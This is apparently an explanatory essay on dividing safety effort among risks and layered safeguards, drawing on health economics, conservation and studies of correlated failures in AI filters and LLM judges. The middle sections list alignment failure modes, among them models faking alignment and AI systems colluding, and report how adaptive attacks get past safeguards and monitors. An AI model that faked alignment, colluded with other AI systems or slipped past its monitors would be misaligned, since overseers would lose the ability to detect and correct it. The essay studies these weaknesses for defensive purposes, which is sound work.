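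Suppose a new model reaches the High level for both biology and hacking, and neither set of safeguards is good enough. The developer has to fix both before release, but the framework has no rule for which should get the next engineer. If release waits for both, the order affects only the delay. The order matters more if employees are already using the model inside the company, or if the budget cannot cover both. Once both sets of safeguards pass, the threshold gives the developer no reason to prefer an improvement that would halve the remaining biological risk over one that would hardly change the risk from hacking.

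There is still a good case for thresholds. An outsider can check whether a company did what it promised at a given level, but would find it hard to audit a claim that the last researcher-year achieved as much on filters as on security. Setting a limit in advance also gives some protection against wishful estimates. A company that wants to release a product has an incentive to conclude that more safety work would achieve little, and acting on that conclusion is harder if the company has already said publicly when it will stop. The protection is weaker when the threshold is vague, as with "meaningful uplift", because wishful thinking can then influence the company's judgement of whether the model has crossed it.

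Limits can also protect particular people. Minimising total risk may leave one group in great danger because protecting it is expensive. A limit on the risk to each worker or resident prevents this.

A funder can combine thresholds with marginal comparisons by first meeting the limits and then allocating the remaining effort according to marginal benefit. In the example, the best division already brings B below 3%, so a 3% limit would not change the allocation. A 2% limit would require 9.2 units for B and leave 0.8 for A, raising the total risk from 4.30% to 4.56%. The funder can then weigh that increase of about a quarter of a percentage point against the benefits of guaranteeing the limit.

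### Ranking by cost-effectiveness

Health economists often rank measures by the cost of saving one year of life. In the best-known attempt to do this across a whole country, Tengs and colleagues compared 587 life-saving measures in the United States. They used net costs and revised published estimates where they could so that all of them followed the same definitions. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved, and there was a wide gap between medicine and toxin control.

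In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated how much this variation mattered. They could find national figures on costs and effects for 185 of the measures, and they asked experts what share of the target population each one reached. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life, according to *Dying Too Soon*, a 1997 report that Tengs wrote for the NCPA, an American think tank. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life, roughly twice as many. Tengs and Graham estimated that this would have saved an additional 60,200 lives a year.

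The NCPA report also compares several ways of spending $210 million on a smaller set of ten measures.

| Way of dividing the money | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Actual pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures with the largest total benefit first | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost first | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

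The simpler rules achieve 90% to 97% of the best result here, largely because they all fully fund advising pregnant women to stop smoking, which alone saves 6,568 years.

The difference between average and marginal cost matters more for reduced risks. If the whole $21.4 billion went to the best measures, they would cost an average of about $17,000 per year of life saved, but the last ones funded would cost about $600,000 per year of life saved. A funder who looked only at the average would expect an extra million dollars to save about 57 years of life, when it would save fewer than two.

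Ranking A, B and C by the average results of past work would be the same mistake. That work removed two points per unit at A, half a point at C and nothing at B, so A would get the whole budget.

### How sound was the estimate of 60,000 lives?

The legal scholar Heinzerling (2002) made the strongest criticism in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of those into effect. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 controls that the agency never imposed as partly in use. Money that was not being spent on these controls could not be moved to other measures.

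Tengs replied that, according to the experts, companies might have adopted some controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found this implausible for controls that cost so much and mostly benefited other people. The study does not list its assumptions for each measure, so readers cannot tell how far the 60,200 figure would fall if they were wrong. Most of the estimated gain came from medicine and injury prevention, and only about 5% from toxin control, but this does not answer Heinzerling's objection, which concerns where the money came from.

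She also found that some measures appeared more than once. Two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, a 22-fold difference. Some of the apparent variation in cost-effectiveness is therefore disagreement between analysts, and reallocating money on the basis of that disagreement would save no lives.

Critics also faulted the study for leaving out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which makes toxin control look worse, and for discounting future years of life by 5% a year. At that rate, a year of life 42 years away counted for about an eighth of a present one. This reduces the value given to preventing cancer, which tends to develop slowly and late in life. Tengs defended discounting with the standard argument that if future lives counted in full, it would always seem better to invest the money and save more people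 later. Heinzerling answered that many environmental harms can only be prevented now.

The United States could plausibly have saved more lives with the same money, because the measured differences in cost are so large, but the figure of 60,000 lives is much less certain. A similar estimate for AI safety would require knowing what developers actually spend on each safeguard, since a funder cannot reallocate effort from a safeguard that exists only in a policy document.

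### Noah's Ark

Conservationists face a similar choice when they have money to protect only some endangered species. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with an ark too small for every animal, and derived a rule for deciding which should board first:

priority = (distinctiveness + direct value) × gain in survival probability ÷ cost

Distinctiveness measures how much diversity would disappear with the species. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains that one way to estimate it is to look at how long ago the species shared an ancestor with its nearest relative. Direct value covers everything else people get from the species, such as milk from goats or the pleasure of seeing pandas. The ranking does not depend on the size of the budget, so Noah can work down the list until the ark is full. The rule closely approximates the best choice.

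A safer species can deserve funding before one in greater danger. Suppose that two equally valuable species each need a $1 million programme, which would raise the first one's chance of survival from 20% to 25% and the second one's from 80% to 95%. The second species should be funded first, because the same money adds 15 percentage points instead of five. A comes before B for the same reason.

For AI risks, the size of the harm replaces the species' value, and the fall in probability replaces the gain in survival. But the ranking depends on the size of the project. A ranks first for a one-unit project, which does slightly more there than at B, while B ranks first for a ten-unit project, which removes 3.2 points there and 1.9 at A. Neither ranking gives the best division of effort between A and B, so a funder should rank small steps wherever the work can be split.

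Weitzman presented the formula as a guide to what conservationists should look at, but it is harder to apply to real species. The simple version leaves out ecological links, such as a predator's need for prey, and including them can reverse the ranking. Perry and Shankar (2017) argue that uncertainty about future conditions also changes the choice. In their version, Noah prepares for bad and unexpected conditions and gives more weight to species that support whole ecosystems.

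## Which of several safeguards against one risk should be strengthened?

After deciding how much effort a risk should receive, a funder still has to divide that effort among the safeguards against it. Developers usually use several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. A safeguard's value therefore depends on how often the others all fail at the same time.

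### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive to recover. To cause extinction, an engineered virus would have to get past all three, so the probability is

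p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience.

Suppose c is 50%, g is 20% and e is 10%, so p is 1%. Halving any one of them lowers p to 0.5%, because p is their product. Taking five percentage points off e also lowers p to 0.5%, but taking five points off c lowers it only to 0.9%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three probabilities the available money can halve the most times. The same reasoning applies to smaller harms such as ransomware, where a company can keep intruders out, catch them before they lock its files, or restore the files from backups.

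A layer that fails nearly 100% of the time is often a poor one to strengthen. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, the damage would almost certainly become global whatever anyone did next, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of on the response in between. A layer that fails 98% of the time stops one case in fifty, and to halve its failure rate it would have to stop about half of all cases, which usually takes a new kind of defence. But a layer may fail almost every time because nobody has built it yet. A first filter for an unprotected chatbot might take a few weeks to build and stop most misuse attempts, so a funder should find out why a layer fails before ruling it out.

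Whether to spread effort over all the layers depends on the budget. This table gives invented figures for the effort needed to halve each probability once, twice and three times.

| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Response | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Resilience | 5 | 10 | 20 |

With three units, a funder should halve c twice, which leaves a quarter of the original risk. Spreading the units evenly would complete only one halving. The funder should start funding response when the budget reaches six units, and resilience when it reaches fifteen. Defence in depth is therefore best for a large budget but not a small one, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also conclude.

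Their argument works only if each halving within a layer costs more than the last. On the exponential return curve, every halving costs the same, so the whole budget, whatever its size, would go to the layer where halving is cheapest.

### When one condition defeats every layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers out of their analysis, and these can change the answer completely. Suppose a developer protects a chatbot with a filter on questions, a filter on answers and human review, and each misses 10% of misuse attempts. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past all three. Now add a 2% chance that the attacker has a stolen copy of the model, on which none of the safeguards runs. The share that gets through is then

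2% + 98% × 0.1% = 2.1%

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single condition defeats several safeguards at once. It makes further layers nearly worthless.

| Change | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10% |
| Halve one layer's ordinary miss rate | 2.05% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% | 2.01% |
| Halve the chance of a stolen copy | 1.10% |

Halving the chance of theft removes about eleven times as much risk as adding a fourth safeguard. A developer that tested only the three safeguards would not discover this, because it would run the tests on its own copy of the model.

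The formula p = c × g × e still holds here, because g and e are the probabilities of failure after the earlier layers have failed. But those probabilities are far higher than the 10% that each safeguard misses in tests. The first layer misses 12% of all attempts, the second misses 25% of what reaches it, and the third misses 70%. A fourth would miss 96%, because most of the attempts that pass three layers come from the stolen copy, and another filter on the original can't stop them.

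Sometimes the common cause is an earlier disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway that others were using for take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "underlying risk factors" for conditions that weaken many defences, and leave open whether reducing these does more good than working on particular risks.

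Safeguards can also fail together without any single event, for instance because some harmful requests are hard for every filter to recognise. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for two safeguards that examine the same input:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, they both fail 1% of the time with no correlation and 4.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.4. Even with that correlation, the second safeguard stops more than half of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if the failures were uncorrelated.

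A less reliable safeguard can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A new one that fails 5% of the time, but only in cases the first also misses, leaves a joint failure rate of 5%. One that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a joint failure rate of 3%.

### Do methods of aligning AI share their weaknesses?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this idea to alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems act as people intend. They set seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing:

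- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance;
- AI abilities grow very far or in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour learned in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

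The table counts how many of the seven apply to each technique, according to Dung and Mai's own table.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the good ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
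| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems | 2 | 0 |

The first three are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. They share five failure modes, and the second and third are also open to collusion, so combining them may protect much less than their number suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they cost so much that companies have little reason to adopt them.

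Dung and Mai draw several research priorities from this. Public projects could develop Scientist AI, since they face less commercial pressure than companies, and political action could make developers more willing to make sacrifices for safety. AI companies could study how to combine debate with representation engineering, because each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. Researchers should also study how alignment training generalises, since every technique except Scientist AI depends on it.

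Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual and contains no measurements. Counting failure modes gives likely and remote conditions equal weight, and cost differs from the other failure modes because it stops people from using a technique but doesn't make the technique fail. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. The discussion names deception as representation engineering's only weakness, but the table adds unsafe generalisation, which debate shares. Dung and Mai call the work exploratory, and it's best read as a list of dependencies to test.

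### What measurements show about filters and judges

Later experiments have tested whether AI safeguards fail together, but they cover filters and automated judges, not the training techniques in Dung and Mai's table. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

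Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. 5.2% of the actions got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

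equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual rates. For the two judges, the result is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

Making a safeguard more accurate did not always help. Extra rules for cloud computing lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Reporting only the lower miss rate would have overstated the value of the extra rules.

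The apparent independence of rules and judges is less certain than the dependence between judges. Yang found no significant correlation between rules and judges but could not establish that there was none. On a set of commands collected by another team, they were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence. Also, nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

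Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two answers and measured how often they made the same mistakes. They estimated the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above five. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues had earlier compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).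 When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of the three leading models alone. Adding diverse judges is only useful if they are also good enough. A different design doesn't guarantee different errors, either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

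Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small open model, using attackers who adapted to each one, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got past each. Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards. Replacing one filter with another type might therefore achieve little here, and it could be better to retrain the model on the requests it answers too readily.

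Testing safeguards one at a time also poorly predicted how they would perform together. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the harmful requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the combined safeguards let through more harmful requests than that count. They also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, while the separate tests had predicted 60%. Adding another safeguard can therefore make a product much less useful while adding little protection.

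### Maintaining a safeguard or improving it

Nuclear engineers use separate measures for what a safeguard could still add and what it already contributes. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines these two importance measures. Risk reduction worth is how far the risk would fall if the safeguard were perfect, which helps engineers decide what to improve. Risk achievement worth is how far the risk would rise if the safeguard disappeared, which helps them decide what to maintain. Vesely and Davis (1985) proposed measures like these for planning inspections, reliability programmes and upgrades to existing plants.

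In the chatbot example, 2.10% of misuse attempts get through. Making one filter perfect on the company's own copy of the model would lower the figure to 2.00%, so the filter's risk reduction worth is 0.10 percentage points. Removing the filter would raise the figure to 2.98%, so its risk achievement worth is 0.88 points. Keeping the filter is therefore worth about nine times as much as perfecting it. Eliminating the chance of a stolen copy would lower the figure by 2.00 points, so theft is by far the best place for improvement.

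The two measures can rank safeguards very differently. Suppose three independent layers fail 1%, 10% and 80% of the time, so the total risk is 0.08%.

| Layer's failure rate | Fall in risk if the layer were perfect | Rise in risk if it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 points | 7.92 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.72 points |
| 80% | 0.08 points | 0.02 points |

Making any one of the three layers perfect would stop everything, so all three have the same risk reduction worth. That measure can't show which layer to improve, and the funder has to return to the halving rule and ask what each halving would cost. But maintaining the layer that fails 1% of the time matters by far the most, because losing it would do about 400 times as much damage as losing the weakest one.

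Neither measure includes the cost of the work or the chance that a safeguard will decay. Suppose that without upkeep the chatbot's filter has a 20% chance of becoming useless over the next year, perhaps because nobody updates it for a new model. Preventing this is worth 20% of 0.88 points, or 0.18 points, which is more than the 0.10 points gained by making the filter perfect.

The same comparison applies to risk A, where a collapse of the safeguards would add 18 points. A unit of upkeep that eliminated a 3% chance of collapse would be worth 0.54 points, slightly more than the 0.52 points from the best first unit of new work in the three-risk example.

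Importance measures also change one safeguard at a time, so they can understate the damage when several lapse together. Losing one of the chatbot's three safeguards adds 0.88 points, but losing two adds 9.7, because only one is left to stop ordinary attempts. A budget cut that ends maintenance on two safeguards is therefore much worse than the sum of their separate figures. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* also cautions that different measures give different insights, and it leaves the final ranking of a plant's components to a panel of experts.

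A developer can estimate what an AI safeguard contributes by running the same attacks with and without it. In the main test by Alotaibi and Ahmed, 74% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected model. When each safeguard was used alone, a separate model that checked requests and answers cut this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Against that attack, keeping the checking model working matters more than refining any of those five. A different kind of attack got past the checking model 19% of the time, even with a much smaller search budget, so developers need to measure that safeguard's contribution again as attacks change.

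## Does reducing one risk change the value of reducing another?

Safeguards against the same risk lower each other's value, because each one leaves less for the others to stop. But reducing one risk can raise the value of reducing a separate one. If either of two catastrophes would end civilisation, preventing one is worth more when the other is unlikely, because a civilisation that avoids the first may still be destroyed by the second.

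### Survival as a product

Suppose that several independent catastrophes could each end the story, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The world survives only if it escapes all of them:

survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Statisticians call these competing risks. Reducing one risk by a percentage point raises the chance of survival by one point multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others. Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% therefore adds 2.5 points to the chance of survival if the only other risk is 50%, and 4.5 points if it is 10%.

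Two projects can also be worth more together than separately. If two independent risks are 50% each, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Halving either risk alone raises that chance to 37.5%, a gain of 12.5 points. Halving both raises it to 56.25%, a gain of 31.25 points, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

It can be right to work on a smaller risk before the largest has been dealt with. With risks of 50% and 10%, cutting the larger by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points, and cutting the smaller by one point raises it by 0.5. Work on the smaller risk is still the better choice if the same effort removes twice as many points there. A further 50% risk that neither project affects would halve both gains and leave their order unchanged. But it could change whether either project is worth the money, compared with spending whose benefits arrive sooner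 or don't depend on survival.

The formula assumes that the risks are independent. If the 10% catastrophe could happen only if the 50% one also happened, perhaps because the same reckless developers would cause both, preventing only the less likely one would save nothing.

The formula also does not apply to harms that people survive. A company that has lost money to a ransomware attack can still lose more to a faulty refund agent. The expected losses add up, so reducing one usually doesn't change the value of reducing the other.

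### How large the risks have to be

Suppose A, B and C, whose remaining risks are 2%, 5% and 1%, would each cause an existential catastrophe. The table compares these risks with ones five and ten times as large.

| Risks of A, B and C | Sum of the risks | Chance that at least one happens | Survival gained by taking one point off A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 1% | 8% | 7.8% | 0.94 points |
| 10%, 25%, 5% | 40% | 35.9% | 0.71 points |
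| 20%, 50%, 10% | 80% | 64% | 0.45 points |

At the original levels, adding the risks gives almost the right total, so a funder can ignore the interaction. At ten times those levels, adding them overstates the total risk by 16 percentage points, and reducing A by one percentage point is less than half as valuable as it would be if A were the only risk.

In this example, competing risks change the best division of a budget much less than they change the value of the whole programme. To maximise survival, a funder should equalise each risk's marginal reduction per unit of effort, divided by the chance of escaping that risk. For the original risks, this moves about 0.04 of the ten units from A to B. For the risks in the bottom row, with effort as productive as before, the best division is about 2.5 units for A and 7.5 for B, instead of 3 and 7. Keeping the old division would lower survival by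 less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The interaction between risks matters more to someone who thinks one of them is very high. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 90% should value a one-point cut in the risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic as a 0.1-point increase in the chance of survival, while someone who sees no danger from AI would value it as a full point. They could therefore disagree about whether to fund the work even if they agreed on every fact about pandemics.

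### One cannot die twice

Economists have studied the same problem in public health, where the competing risks are diseases. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, object that evaluators typically judge a disease programme only by its effect on the disease it targets. They argue that a programme against one disease can also reduce deaths from others.

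The argument starts from the fact that, as Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, an earlier version of the paper, put it, an individual cannot die twice. A person's length of life is the shortest of the lifetimes that the separate causes of death would allow:

length of life = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Someone who will die of heart disease at 60 gains nothing by postponing a fatal cancer from 70 to 80. It makes sense to spend on postponing the heart disease first, and to spend on the cancer only once both would cause death at the same age. People who do this will tend to equalise their risks.

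Dow and colleagues argue that a free vaccine against one cause of death gives people a reason to guard against the rest, because they can now expect to live long enough to benefit. Total mortality should then fall by more than the deaths the vaccine itself prevents, so an evaluation that holds other causes of death constant will underestimate the programme's benefit. Sceptics of single-disease programmes had argued instead that saving people from one disease achieves little if another will soon kill them.

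To test this, Dow and colleagues used the United Nations' Expanded Programme on Immunization, which includes tetanus vaccination for pregnant women. The vaccine protects newborns from tetanus but has no direct effect on their weight. If it leads mothers to invest more in a pregnancy because the child is more likely to survive, however, babies should be heavier. Using household surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe that followed mothers over time, they estimated how vaccination changed the probability that a baby would have a particular birth weight, and found a strong effect. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu, 2008) describes the test.

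Mwabu found a similar association in Kenya, using a 1994 survey of over 10,000 households. Only 54% of the children had a recorded birth weight, mostly because babies born at home were not weighed, so Mwabu corrected for the missing weights. The survey also lacked the data to test whether mothers' behaviour explained the association.

A referee of Mwabu's paper objected to this approach because a statistical model that assigns the vaccine an effect on birth weight looks inconsistent if the vaccine has no direct effect. Mwabu replied that the estimate captures other care that the survey did not measure, and would fall to zero if researchers could account for all of that care. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't explain why vaccinated mothers receive more care. They may have sought more because they reasoned that the child now had better prospects. They may also have received other help on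 the same clinic visit, which would raise birth weight without any such reasoning.

Oster (2012) tested the incentive more directly in *HIV and sexual behavior change*. Untreated HIV kills roughly ten years after infection. A man who would otherwise live another 11 years loses one year by catching it, while a man who would otherwise live another 50 loses 40. People who face fewer other dangers should therefore take more care to avoid HIV.

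Oster used surveys from 14 African countries between 2001 and 2007. Because risky sex spreads HIV and would distort a simple comparison of places, Oster predicted each area's infection rate from its distance to the virus's origin in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. More distant areas had less HIV, but their rates of premarital sex before the epidemic had been no different.

Among married people, a doubling of the infection rate reduced the chance of having several partners by 20%, but unmarried people showed no significant change. The response also depended on other dangers, as the theory predicts. Risky behaviour fell considerably in areas without malaria, but the estimates suggest it rose in areas with a lot of malaria. Oster calculated malaria levels from climate alone so people's use of bed nets could not distort the comparison. But malarial areas may differ from others in ways besides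 mortality, and Oster acknowledges that the evidence falls short of a randomised test.

### What uncertainty does to the argument

Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts the reasoning of Dow and colleagues for people who know when each disease would kill them. Real people don't know this, and the case for equalising risks then fails. If each cause of death strikes at a constant yearly rate, then

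life expectancy = 1 ÷ (sum of the yearly rates)

Suppose two diseases each kill 1% of people a year. People would live an average of 100 more years with only one of the diseases, and 50 with both. Halving one disease's death rate raises the average from 50 to 67 years even if the other's stays the same, whereas in the version with known dates, working on only one disease would have added nothing.

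Progress against one disease still makes progress against the other more valuable. Halving the first rate adds 17 years, and then halving the second adds another 33. But effort no longer has to go to the most immediate threat to be worthwhile.

Chang also doubts that a programme against one disease will always lead people to do more about others. Money spent on prevention leaves less to live on. Cheaper protection against one disease could lead people to spend less on avoiding another, depending on how strongly they value extra years compared with a comfortable life.

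A funder of AI safety work can rely on the product formula whatever other people do. The spillovers that Dow and colleagues predict are less dependable because they require someone else to notice that one risk has fallen and choose to spend more on the next.

### When worthwhile projects crowd each other out

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that catastrophes interact differently when they leave survivors who are poorer. It also shows that a society may be right not to prevent some of these catastrophes, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

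Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which will halve consumption at a future date unless society averts it. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption, so a loss reduces welfare more when people are already poor.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
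| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to avert one of the catastrophes while the other still threatened. Averting either one costs 35%, so each project is worthwhile when considered alone. But once society has committed to averting one, it would give up at most 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other. That would still cost 35%, so society should avert only one.

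The willingness to pay falls because the remaining catastrophe would now hit a society that expects to be better off in future. Martin and Pindyck find that the threat of one catastrophe raises the value of averting another, from 33% of consumption to 40% in this example. A catastrophe that impoverishes people leaves them less able to bear another loss. The effect reverses when either catastrophe would kill everyone, because the second risk can cancel the benefit of escaping the first. Progress on one risk can therefore raise or lower the value of work on another, depending on whether the catastrophes would kill everyone or leave survivors poorer.

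The general model allows any number of catastrophes, which strike at random and can happen more than once. For each one, w is the largest share of its consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it, and τ is the share it would actually have to give up. A further number, η, measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people become richer. Martin and Pindyck note that economists usually put η between 2 and 5. They convert w and τ into measures of benefit and cost:

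B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

score = (1 + sum of the B values) ÷ product of the (1 + K) values

They summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is going to avert one catastrophe with benefit B₁, a second is worth averting as well only if

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require only that this ratio exceed 1.

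In another of their examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes, here called P, Q and R. Society would give up as much as half its consumption to avert P, and doing so would cost a third of consumption. It would give up as much as three-eighths to avert Q, and the same for R, and averting either one would cost a fifth. B and K are therefore 1 and 0.5 for P, and 0.6 and 0.25 for both Q and R.

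| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| P | 1.33 |
| P and Q | 1.39 |
| P, Q and R | 1.37 |
| Q and R | 1.41 |

P is the best single choice, but the best plan leaves it out. A government that started with P and then added whatever helped most would stop at P and Q. The step-by-step procedure that found the best division between A and B fails here because each project changes the value of the others. In general, a planner has to compare every possible combination, which means eight for three catastrophes and over a million for 20. The planner can shorten the search by dropping any project that costs more than society would pay for it on its own, since it never belongs in the best set.

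Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose society faces many identical catastrophes and would give up 2% of its consumption to avert any one of them, while averting each costs 1.5%. Every project passes the ordinary cost-benefit test, but society should carry out only 17 of them if η is 2, and six if η is 4.

### Why most safety projects escape this problem

Research grants are too small for this rule to affect them. If η is 2 and a first project is worth 0.1% of the world's consumption, the benefit-cost ratio that a second project must exceed rises only from 1 to 1.001. The UK's £27 million Alignment Project costs much less than 0.1% of world consumption.

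Even a cheap project raises the required ratio for others if it averts an enormous catastrophe, because the increase depends on the project's benefit, not its cost. If society would give up half its consumption to avert the first catastrophe, the required ratio doubles to 2. But a second project that was worth 10% of consumption and cost 0.1% would have a ratio of about 111 and would still pass easily. The rule changes decisions only when a project's costs are fairly close to its benefits. That might be true of a policy that cost several per cent of the world's consumption, as a long halt to AI development could.

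A foundation with a fixed budget also turns down worthwhile projects, but simply because it runs out of money. The shadow price λ described earlier sets the cutoff. Martin and Pindyck's rule would apply even to a government that could raise as much money as it liked, because the taxes would make people poorer.

The result also depends on η. When η equals 1, the ordinary cost-benefit test gives the right answer however large the projects are. When η is above 1, the formulas cannot be applied to extinction, because they treat a fall in consumption to zero as an infinite loss. They are better suited to disasters such as a severe pandemic or a terrorist attack. Even for these, Martin and Pindyck describe their contribution as largely theoretical, because the likelihoods and the costs of prevention are hard to determine.

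### Surviving or flourishing

The product formula can also include how good the future would be if the world survives. The philosopher William MacAskill takes this approach in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in a 2025 series from a research organisation, which he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse. The expected value of the future is then

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if we survive

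with the value of the future measured as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Work on survival reduces the chance of a permanent fall to a future of almost no value, as *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* explains, and this includes extinction. Work on flourishing raises the value of the future given survival.

MacAskill thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but a surviving civilisation should expect to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If those figures were exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future would be 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would raise the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, there is 36 times as much room to improve flourishing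 as survival.

The argument for flourishing depends mainly on the claim that the future's value would be low even if we survive, and less on optimism about survival. Flourishing has more room for gain whenever that value, as a share of the best possible future, is lower than the chance of survival. For example, if the share is 10% and the chance of survival is 50%, guaranteeing survival would add five percentage points of the best possible value, while making the future perfect if we survive would add 45.

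Many people would dispute that claim. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous version of today's world would be 90% as good as the best achievable future would reach the opposite conclusion. On that view, if the chance of survival is 80%, guaranteeing survival would add 18 percentage points of expected value, while ensuring the best future if we survive would add only eight.

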